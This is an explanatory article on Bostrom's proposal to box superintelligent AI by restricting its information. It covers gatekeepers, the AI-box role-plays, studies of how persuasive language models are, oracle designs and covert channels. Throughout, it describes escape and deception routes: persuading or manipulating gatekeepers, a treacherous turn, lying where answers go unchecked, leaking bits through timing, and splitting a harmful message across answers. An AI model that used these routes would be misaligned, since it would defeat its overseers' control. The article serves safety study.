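# Informational capability control: Bostrom's proposal to restrict an AI's information

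## What the term means and where it sits in Bostrom's classification

Informational capability control is a proposed way to keep a superintelligent machine safe by restricting what it can send to the outside world, what it can learn about that world, or both. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the best-known account of these restrictions in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how people might keep control of such a machine.

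Bostrom does not use the phrase "informational capability control" in that chapter, and he discusses outgoing and incoming information under separate headings. Later readers have tended to combine the two.

### The control problem

Bostrom starts from the principal–agent problem, a standard topic in economics. A principal appoints an agent to act for them, but the agent has its own interests and often knows things the principal does not. John Danaher's August 2014 commentary for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) gives the example of a house buyer who hires someone to view properties and negotiate. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent mostly wants the fee.

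Bostrom argues that a project to build a superintelligence faces two principal–agent problems (pp. 127–128). The first is between the sponsor and the human developers. Ordinary management can deal with it through background checks, version control and independent auditors, but these take time and money, and a project in a close race may skimp on them. In an endnote, Bostrom traces the delegation from voters to a politician, a government department, a contractor and finally a technician, who enters the office at night and rewrites the machine's goal in the technician's own favour. The second problem is between the developers and the machine. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" only for this second problem, and thinks it calls for new techniques.

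Most engineers would rely on testing. They try a new technology in the laboratory, then in small field studies, and then roll it out gradually, ready to stop if trouble appears. Unlike a drug in a trial, a machine that can plan might behave well in order to win approval. Whatever its goals, it has reason to cooperate while it is weak and people are deciding whether to release it, and to stop cooperating once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A test result changes the odds of safety only to the extent that a safe machine is more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. If a safe machine always passes and an unsafe but calculating one passes 99 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by only 100/99. Bostrom keeps behavioural testing as one auxiliary measure among several because misbehaviour during development would still reveal a problem, even though good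 behaviour does not establish that the machine is safe.

A project must also have its control method in place before the system becomes superintelligent (p. 129), because a machine with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, could refuse any later correction. The method therefore has to work in the first system to reach that level. This part of the argument depends on one system gaining a large lead over all others. If several systems of similar strength emerged together, the deadline would be less strict, though Bostrom expects that such a balance might require careful coordination between projects unless progress were slow.

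Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, cites two people who thought the problem was easier than Bostrom did. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought that Bostrom had neglected simple ways of cutting an AI's power, including shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and remarked that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its makers regretted. Both remedies require somebody to notice that something is wrong. Bostrom worries about a machine that gives no sign of trouble until switching it off would no longer work, and he discounts a clean record so far as evidence of safety. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system could become able to deceive its makers before they realized it was gaining that ability.

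### Two classes and eight methods

Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control, which limits what the superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. The table condenses his summary on page 143.

| Class | Method | What the project does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a restricted, approved channel; the confinement may be physical or informational |
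| Capability control | Incentive methods | Puts the system in an environment where cooperation serves its own ends |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limits the system's cognitive abilities or its power over key internal processes |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Runs diagnostic tests, possibly in secret, and shuts the system down at signs of danger |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Writes out the goals or rules for the system to follow |
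| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Gives the system goals of deliberately small scope |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Specifies a procedure by which the system works out what values or rules to follow |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Starts from a mind with acceptable motives, such as a human one, and raises its intelligence |

The EA Forum wiki entry *Capability control method* uses the same four headings for the first class. Neither list has a separate heading for information.

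Capability control here means any limit on the results a system can bring about, so "capability" is broader than intelligence or skill. For example, one of the incentive methods is social integration, in which the machine lives among agents of comparable power and is penalized for breaking their rules. This method works on the machine's reasons for acting, but Bostrom explains in an endnote that it still counts as capability control because it doesn't change the machine's final goals and instead puts outcomes in which it defects and escapes the penalty out of its reach.

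Another incentive scheme does not fit that definition neatly. The project gives the machine "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences that it values for their own sake, in return for good conduct. In Bostrom's example (p. 133), the next token carries 99% of all the utility that the machine can still gain. The machine has at least a 2% risk of losing that token if it rebels and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates. A cooperative machine can also expect to receive most of the remaining 1% of utility, so rebelling would lower its expected utility. The scheme fails if the machine doubts that its operators will deliver the tokens, or if the operators cannot judge whether its work is really in their interest. It also requires the project to make the machine want tokens first, which is motivation selection. Bostrom openly presents the scheme as a combination of the two classes, but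 Danaher still found the category confusing because of this overlap.

Tripwires can monitor a system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its internal processes. For example, developers might install a fake network port that triggers a shutdown if the machine tries to use it. How much safety this adds depends on what people do after a tripwire is triggered. Bostrom points out that they gain nothing if impatient managers make a token change and switch the machine back on.

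Boxing is the method that matters most for information, and the chapter covers its physical half first. Physical containment takes away robotic arms and other manipulators, leaving only specific output channels. In 1975 Steven Dompier wrote a program for the Altair 8800, an early home computer, that made the unshielded machine give off radio waves and play music through a nearby transistor radio. A contained superintelligence might still influence electronic equipment in the same way, merely by computing, so Bostrom would enclose it in a metal mesh. Such surprises also lead him to suggest a limit on confidence. Someone who has been certain N times that a system was finally safe, and was wrong every time, may assign a probability of at most 1/(N + 1) to its being safe the next time, which is one in five after four mistakes.

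Physical containment is nevertheless easy to build, works with many designs, combines with most other methods, and seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without it. Its main drawbacks are a less useful machine and a false sense of security.

### Where the name comes from

The other half of boxing is informational containment, which Bostrom defines on page 130 as restricting what information may leave the box. The obvious step is to keep the machine off communications networks, although the machine could still persuade people who talk to it to release it. The book's index is consistent with this narrow reading, since the sub-entry "informational" under "boxing" lists only page 130.

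Bostrom discusses incoming information five pages later, under stunting. There he describes limits on a system's intellectual faculties "or its access to information", and adds that a project could also restrict the inflow to a boxed system. He then considers a machine that receives facts about only one narrow domain, which he calls data deprivation, and argues that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little. But the stunting row in his summary table covers only cognitive capabilities and internal processes, and no other row covers limits on what a system can learn.

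Bostrom also suggests restricting information through a machine's goals. A machine that only answers questions could be given the goal of using only designated resources, such as a stored snapshot of the internet (p. 146). This is domesticity, a form of motivation selection. Bostrom's scheme therefore distinguishes between keeping a machine from live data with a barrier and doing so with a goal, even if the machine ends up reading the same files.

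The phrase "informational capability control" probably derives from an earlier paper on controlling a question-answering AI. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) pairs "physical" with "epistemic" (knowledge-related) capability control in section 4.1, and the epistemic kind covers both what the AI can learn and what it can pass on. Replacing "epistemic" with "informational", the adjective in Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the phrase. This derivation is an inference from the wording and from Bostrom's part in both works, but it would explain why the phrase suggests a broader category than the one on page 130 of the book.

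The idea of sealing a machine off from the flow of information is older than either text. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would develop advanced AI inside a simulated world closed off from their own. The Bostrom chapter cites Chalmers in a note to its passage on complete isolation, which is difficult because a system stops being isolated as soon as anyone observes it. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's problem as one of confinement, a term from computer security. Yampolskiy considered limiting the machine to yes-or-no answers, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues report in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), and concluded that people should never let an AI out of its box. Bostrom makes a much weaker commitment,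 treating the box as something to rely on only for a while.

Within weeks of the 2014 book's publication, Danaher defined informational containment more broadly than Bostrom had, as restricting the flow "into and out of the AI". He pictures an AI as a sensor, a processor and an actuator, so a box must control both what enters and what leaves. His extreme case is a machine that receives questions by teletype and answers only yes or no. He notes that stunting, when it limits the data an AI can process, seems to overlap with informational containment. That is largely because his definition includes incoming information. On page 130 of the book, the term covers only outgoing information, and under that definition the two methods barely overlap.

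Others have also split limits on incoming information between boxing and stunting. In the discussion below Grace's post, one participant listed limits on output channels under boxing, limits on access to information under stunting, and limits on sensory input under "stunting/boxing". Alfonseca and colleagues summarise boxing as "limiting sensors and actuators" and stunting as running the AI on inferior hardware or with inferior data. Sensors and data both supply the AI with information, so their summary places input limits under both methods.

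The 2012 paper supports the wider usage, which is harmless as a label but blurs a difference in purpose. A limit on outgoing information is meant to stop a machine that may already have the information it needs to do harm, while a limit on incoming information is meant to keep it from getting that information. Either could succeed where the other failed. A machine with complete information about its keepers might have no way to contact them, and one with information only about chemistry might be able to communicate freely with the outside world. An argument against one limit therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

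### Bostrom's general verdict

Bostrom opens Chapter 12 by calling capability control as a whole "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" (p. 185). Unless people plan to keep a superintelligence bottled up forever, he writes, they will have to master motivation selection. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him putting it more sharply: nobody can expect to keep such a genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time", although he still allowed that limits might be useful in the early stages of development.

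An auxiliary method can still be useful. Bostrom warns against ranking the methods and using only the best one, because even a fairly insecure method may be worth having if it is easy to add and does not exclude anything better (p. 144). For instance, a box and a domesticated goal go well together, because the machine cannot easily leave and, if all goes well, does not want to. How much the combination adds depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If they did, and each failed one time in ten, both would fail together one time in a hundred. But a superintelligence clever enough to defeat one might well defeat the other, in which case the chance of both failing stays close to one in ten. Bostrom's rule of thumb is to design every safeguard as if it were the only one, because a combination of flawed safeguards can still fail.

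Bostrom thinks boxing could apply partly to a "genie", his term for a system that carries out commands, but not at all to a "sovereign", which has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Anyone who wants a superintelligence to act freely on humanity's behalf must therefore get its motives right, however good the available boxes are.

Grace gave another reason for calling the measure temporary. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to "just stall" a superintelligence without giving people a way to use it fully. Sooner or later, she argued, someone less careful will run an AI without such constraints, and it will overtake the controlled one, even if the controlled one never escapes. She compared capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. Bostrom likewise says that a severely stunted machine would be safe, but that some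 other system would set off the intelligence explosion instead, perhaps slightly later (p. 136). A political scientist commenting on Grace's post added that talk of what "we" should do hides the rival states and agencies involved, some of which will be more careless than others.

Grace then suggested that her own point might be too pessimistic. An AI under capability control might be almost as useful as an unconstrained one that shared its makers' goals, if people interacted with it in the right way. Failing that, it might at least help them reach a more stable situation. If she is right, a careful project need not fall behind, and a temporary measure could last long enough for people to develop its replacement with the AI's help. Both outcomes depend on how much useful work people can get out of a machine while letting very little information through.

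## Restricting what leaves the system

To restrict outgoing information, Bostrom first proposes keeping the machine off communications networks (pp. 130–131). Otherwise it could write to people and get them to act for it, so removing its physical manipulators would achieve little.

### The gatekeeper

A boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate, as *Superintelligence 13* notes in its summary of the chapter. The people who communicate with the AI and could release it are its gatekeepers. Bostrom objects to relying on them because human beings "are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligent schemer. Unlike a lock, a gatekeeper has to listen and use judgement, so what the machine says is bound to affect what the gatekeeper does.

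The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry last updated in 2020, lists several ways a machine might try to persuade people to release it. It could offer its liberator wealth and power, or claim that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It could also predict a real disaster, wait for it to happen, and then say it would have prevented the disaster if it had been free. This last approach might involve no lies, so training gatekeepers to spot falsehoods would not be enough.

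An AI can also act on the outside world without a gatekeeper deciding to let it out of its box. If the people on a project ask it for a piece of software, they will presumably run it, and the AI can act through that software if it does something they didn't understand when they approved it.

A project might try to protect its gatekeepers by allowing only text, which removes tone of voice and images. Bostrom thinks this adds little protection, and points out that books can move their readers too (note 7). The machine would have an advantage over a book because it could answer each objection as the reader raised it. But books rarely persuade forewarned readers to do the one thing they have resolved not to do.

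The strictest restriction is to give the machine no output at all. It would then be useless, since nobody would learn anything from it, and any observation would still end the isolation. The machine's power draw, its memory use and the traces left after shutdown all depend on what it has computed, so checking any of them reveals information. A machine that expected someone to look could shape what they found.

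This argument shows that some information always gets out of a box that people observe, but not that the amount is always enough to be dangerous. A power reading gives an observer much less information than a page of text does, and the machine would have to predict how the observer would interpret it. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and a project has to decide how much information to let out in return for a more useful machine.

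### The AI-box role-plays

When Bostrom wrote the book, there was little evidence on how well people could resist a machine's arguments. He cites a role-play (note 6) that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002 in response to people who said they could not imagine anything a machine might say that would make them release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the machine in a private text chat for at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed. Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played in July for $20, both let him out.

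Yudkowsky wrote down a full protocol only after the second game, though he reports that he followed the AI player's part of it in both. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI, and may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. Tricks do not count, so a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a device that a real AI could use to escape has not lost. The gatekeeper may refuse without giving a reason but must keep talking until the time is up.

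Other rules favour the AI player, who decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has supplied one, and the gatekeeper cannot then declare that the cure killed the patients. A real machine would have to produce a cure that worked, although a superintelligence might be able to.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger stakes. He won the first and lost the other two, so gatekeepers released him in three games out of five. Justin Corwin ran another 26 games. According to the Alignment Forum entry, gatekeepers released both men many times but not every time. Corwin set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had come to him.

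Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and five games are too few to estimate the release rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not, because his policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to box advanced AI and said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. That policy selects for confident gatekeepers, but also for people interested enough in the subject to argue about it for two hours.

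The size of the stakes may also have mattered. Gatekeepers released the AI in both low-stakes games but in only one of the three high-stakes games, and the gatekeeper who lost that one later described being indifferent to the money. Five games are too few to establish a pattern, but they give reason to doubt that the results apply to a real box, where a gatekeeper who mistakenly released the AI could lose everything. A real machine could also offer the gatekeeper much more than a player in a game could.

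Outsiders cannot examine the winning arguments, because the rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from dismissing an argument by saying it would not have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents them from learning whether the argument relied on the experiment being a game. For instance, a gatekeeper might have declared the AI free so that other people would take the danger more seriously. The protocol bans appeals to real-world considerations, but readers have only the players' word that they followed it.

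Yudkowsky's protocol also gives a single gatekeeper sole power over the box. In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser's thread on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, one participant passed on a colleague's counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because a jail has checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards. Byzantine Laser suggested that people who have little or no contact with the AI should control its links to the outside world. Yudkowsky had listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant of his game, but left others to try it. Dividing control would make it harder for the AI to escape through one persuasive conversation. It would help less against a harmful design that the whole committee approved because none of its members understood it.

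Bostrom's argument does not depend on the role-plays being representative. If a human player can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence presumably can too, and it could also succeed where a human fails. The first inference is reasonable for a box with one guard and few rules. The second is hard to dispute, but it means that failed role-plays could never show that a box is safe, however many there were. Evidence about how persuasive machines are, and how this changes as they improve, is more informative.

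### Measured persuasion by language models

Several research groups have compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations. Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online for the main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful.

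Participants chose the answer they were being persuaded to give 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. These figures include people who would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy is a better guide to the effect. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, which fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did.

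Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterward, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in the same way. A gatekeeper who caught a machine misleading them might become similarly wary, although a superintelligence would have good reason to avoid lies that the gatekeeper could detect.

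In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive overall, but it was better at misleading people, who accepted its wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders.

More recent models have been tested against much stronger human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and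 how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

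The debaters chose the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they then practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for conversations with professional canvassers.

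One part of the research is directly relevant to informational containment because it restricted the AI's output. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

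Limiting how much a system can send therefore makes it less persuasive, at least when its advantage comes mainly from volume. However, the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a superintelligence might be able to choose better arguments instead of sending more. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so it does not show whether a gatekeeper would benefit more from shorter messages or longer pauses between them.

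Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader gave them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is more reassuring for public opinion than for boxing an AI, since a gatekeeper who regretted a release the next morning might already be too late.

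Some studies have found language models as persuasive as humans or more so, and others have found them less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled such studies and attributed much of the wide variation in their results to context.

Guarding a boxed AI is rather different from these experiments, none of which asked a warned gatekeeper to protect one important decision. The quiz takers had a warning of sorts, but they lost only a little money by accepting a wrong answer. In the policy experiments, the AI persuaded 48% of the people who had initially opposed the position, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans. That is a large effect, but changing a survey answer carries no penalty, and the participants had no duty to resist.

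A gatekeeper's job also lasts much longer than an experiment. If each conversation independently carried a one-in-1,000 chance of release, the chance of at least one release in 1,000 conversations would be about 63%. A gatekeeper could therefore get through a test of a few dozen conversations without releasing the AI and still be likely to release it within a few years of daily use.

### Current practice

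Developers make little attempt to keep their systems' output from the public. Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Users bring chatbots into public political debates, and campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These systems lack both of the first two protections Bostrom considered, a machine cut off from the network and a small group of people who control access to it.

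Bostrom proposed the box for a superintelligence, so connecting weaker systems to the network does not contradict his advice. But connecting them may make the advice harder to follow later, because a developer that wanted to box a more capable successor would have to withhold the kind of network access its customers already rely on.

Messaging services and other platforms use authentication and verification to control who can reach their users, and Hackenburg and colleagues think such controls will probably increase as AI becomes more powerful. These controls may keep a system from contacting a particular person, but they don't protect someone who has chosen to talk to it.

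## Systems that may give only short answers

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Its operators can decide the form of its answers, and in the strictest case it may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The AI in the Hackenburg experiments lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write replies of roughly human length, but it could still make an argument. A one-word answer is too short to contain an argument, so the case for restricting output is strongest when the list of permitted answers is very short.

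### Why Bostrom thought oracles the easiest type to box

Bostrom argues that all the standard boxing methods work on an oracle because its only job is to produce answers (pp. 146–147). A genie that builds things needs manipulators and materials, and he doubts that any wall could reliably hold a superintelligence that had both. He also thinks people would gain little from equipping a genie this way, since an oracle could give them a blueprint to inspect and follow themselves (p. 148).

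An oracle can also have a fairly simple goal, which is to give true, non-manipulative answers and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. An oracle that valued its accuracy across all future questions would have a reason to steer people toward easy questions. Bostrom therefore suggests loading a single question into the oracle's memory and having it stop as soon as it answers. The operators would reset the machine before asking another question.

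None of this makes an oracle less powerful than other types. It could explain step by step how to do what a genie would do, or write the source code for a genie (p. 150). Its answers could also give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else, and keeping it in a box does not prevent that.

Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful, if people ask it for things that are hard to find but easy to check (p. 147). Bostrom's main example is a mathematical proof. Finding one may take more insight than any human has, but a simple mechanical procedure can check it. Lean, a program that does this, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so readers don't have to trust the author, though they still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

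A full proof is much longer than one word, but the operators could run the checker inside the box and release only the fact that it had accepted a proof. *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, grants that people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof, but objects that nobody can see how to "save the world" with one. Mathematicians would also lose the ideas in the proof, which they often want more than the verdict.

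When answers take a lot of resources to check, Bostrom would check a random sample. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers, 30 of them false, and the operators check 100. The chance that they miss all 30 is about 4%. But if the oracle tells a single lie where it matters most, they have a 90% chance of missing it. Sampling also fails for answers that nobody could verify, since a deceptive oracle could lie only when it expected that people couldn't check.

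Bostrom's other safeguard is to ask several oracles, with slightly different code and information, and to show people an answer only if all of them agree. Oracles that cannot communicate should find the truth the easiest answer to agree on, because there are many possible lies but only one truth. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point. However, similar machines might also choose the same lie.

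Bostrom would use an untrusted oracle to help with AI safety, for instance by asking whether a proposed design has a serious flaw and for an explanation in twenty words or fewer. But he would limit the number of such questions, because "it might not take many bits" for a skilled manipulator to get its way (p. 148).

### How much short answers can carry

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A channel with *n* possible answers carries at most log₂(*n*) bits per answer, so an answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. Twenty yes/no answers carry up to 20 bits and can pick out one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages, which is enough to spell any sequence of four letters but not every sequence of five.

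To understand one of those million messages, a reader needs to know which pattern of answers stands for which message. Operators who don't know this learn only the answers to their own questions. The amount of information released also grows slowly. An oracle that gives 20 yes/no answers a day releases 7,300 bits in a year, about as much as 900 characters of ordinary computer text.

These figures count only the information in the answer itself. If the operators can see in which second of a minute an answer arrives, its timing can carry up to log₂(60), or about 5.9, more bits, several times as much as the answer. A project that relied on these figures would have to release answers on a fixed schedule.

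Counting bits also doesn't account for what the answers are about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cite the 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box* for the danger that an oracle's answers could subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. Even accurate answers can change events. Suppose a government asks whether a bank will fail this month and publishes the reply. "Yes" might start a run that brings the bank down, while "no" might calm depositors and save it. In that case, either answer would turn out to be true, and the oracle would decide the bank's fate with one bit.

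An oracle's choice of answer would depend on its goals. In a reply quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, a later post in Grace's reading group, Yudkowsky tells people who hoped an oracle would not need goals that a machine needs them to decide how to think, what to learn and which of countless possible responses to select. People overlook this because answering a simple question, such as what time it is, does not feel like pursuing a goal. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early critique of oracles, Yudkowsky also asks whether the machine would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do, and warn them of any danger. Restricting it to short answers would make such a warning harder to give.

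### Two oracles with different incentives

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. In their deliberately pessimistic model, at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximizing oracle would give such an answer.

Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. After it answers, a random process decides between two outcomes. Usually the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true result and scores the answer automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and write the reward as

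R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score. A suitable score is −(F − o)², which penalizes the square of the error. If a share price is equally likely to end at 10 or 20, an answer of 15 has an expected penalty of 25, while an answer of 10 has an expected penalty of 50. The oracle does best by reporting its honest average.

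Under this rule, the answers that people read never affect the reward, so the oracle gets no reward for manipulating its readers. Its answers can therefore be any length, since its safety comes from the reward rule rather than from a limit on how much it can write.

The drawback is that the system predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. This error is a serious problem for stock tips but much less of one for disaster warnings, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

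The design also needs a scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, and questions precise enough for that system to score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must be prepared to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. If the original oracle expected them to do that, it would predict a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer, and its forecast would no longer be independent of oracles' answers.

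Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", chooses from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. The operators might build the list by estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. For example, the oracle could choose which of N companies will have the best-performing shares over the next week. Its reward would be (N − r)/(N − 1), where r is the rank of the company it chose. With 11 companies, the reward is 1 for choosing the best, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

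People do read these answers, so questions like the one about the bank remain dangerous. The safest questions are those whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The reward must also cover only one answer at a time, because an oracle that pursued later rewards could split a harmful message across several answers that are harmless on their own.

Splitting a question between two oracles can create the same risk. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check and reward the first half before starting the second oracle, the method is safe under the model's assumptions. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and both could gain from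 its effect, even if each half is on a list of safe answers.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, extend the idea to an agent that can hold a long conversation. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

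BoMAI acts only to maximize reward in the current episode. It could affect the outside world through the operator, but only after the operator had left. By then the episode's rewards would already be fixed, so power over the outside world would not help BoMAI increase them.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might conclude that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than what the operator typed. Both theories fit its experience as long as nobody tampers with the memory. If it believed the memory theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the stored number.

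The remedy is a bias toward models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells for this starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of ten billion. A model that tracks only the room should need fewer cells than one that also tracks how the outside world responds. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Their theorem is

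lim (β → 0) P(there is an episode after which BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

A strong enough penalty can bring the probability that BoMAI will eventually stop having a reason to seek power outside the room as close to 1 as desired. A separate theorem shows that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions during some early episodes.

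The safety theorem assumes that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, so in practice BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory.

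The penalty also reduces the initial weight of the true model, which loosens the proven limit on how often BoMAI needs its mentor. The theorem does not establish when the safe period begins, and Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the time before it. They expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The algorithm requires far more computation than any real computer can perform.

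BoMAI would have another weakness even if all the assumptions held. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, who may not be able to tell a correct solution from a merely persuasive one. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people could find the mistake and try again. But an operator who left the room with a faulty design for a power station could do a lot of damage before anyone found the mistake, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause that damage.

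All three designs depend on both of Bostrom's classes of control, limiting what a machine can do and shaping its goals. The sealed room and the short list of answers limit capability, but a machine that valued later rewards could use either to prepare its escape. The room works only if BoMAI values nothing beyond the current episode, and the oracles must value their rewards exactly as the designers intended. Bostrom recommended combining the two classes for oracles, but these designs require it, so a project could not use them to postpone the problem of giving a machine the right goals.

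### Why a few bits can do great harm

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking confidential data that it needs. In his example, a customer gives private data to a service program, whose owner must receive a copy of the bill but not the data. If the program calculates the bill, the amount might reveal something about the data. The bill would then be a covert channel, a route by which information leaves a system without anyone intending it. Lampson recommended closing such channels where possible, for example by having the customer calculate the bill, and otherwise limiting how much information they could carry.

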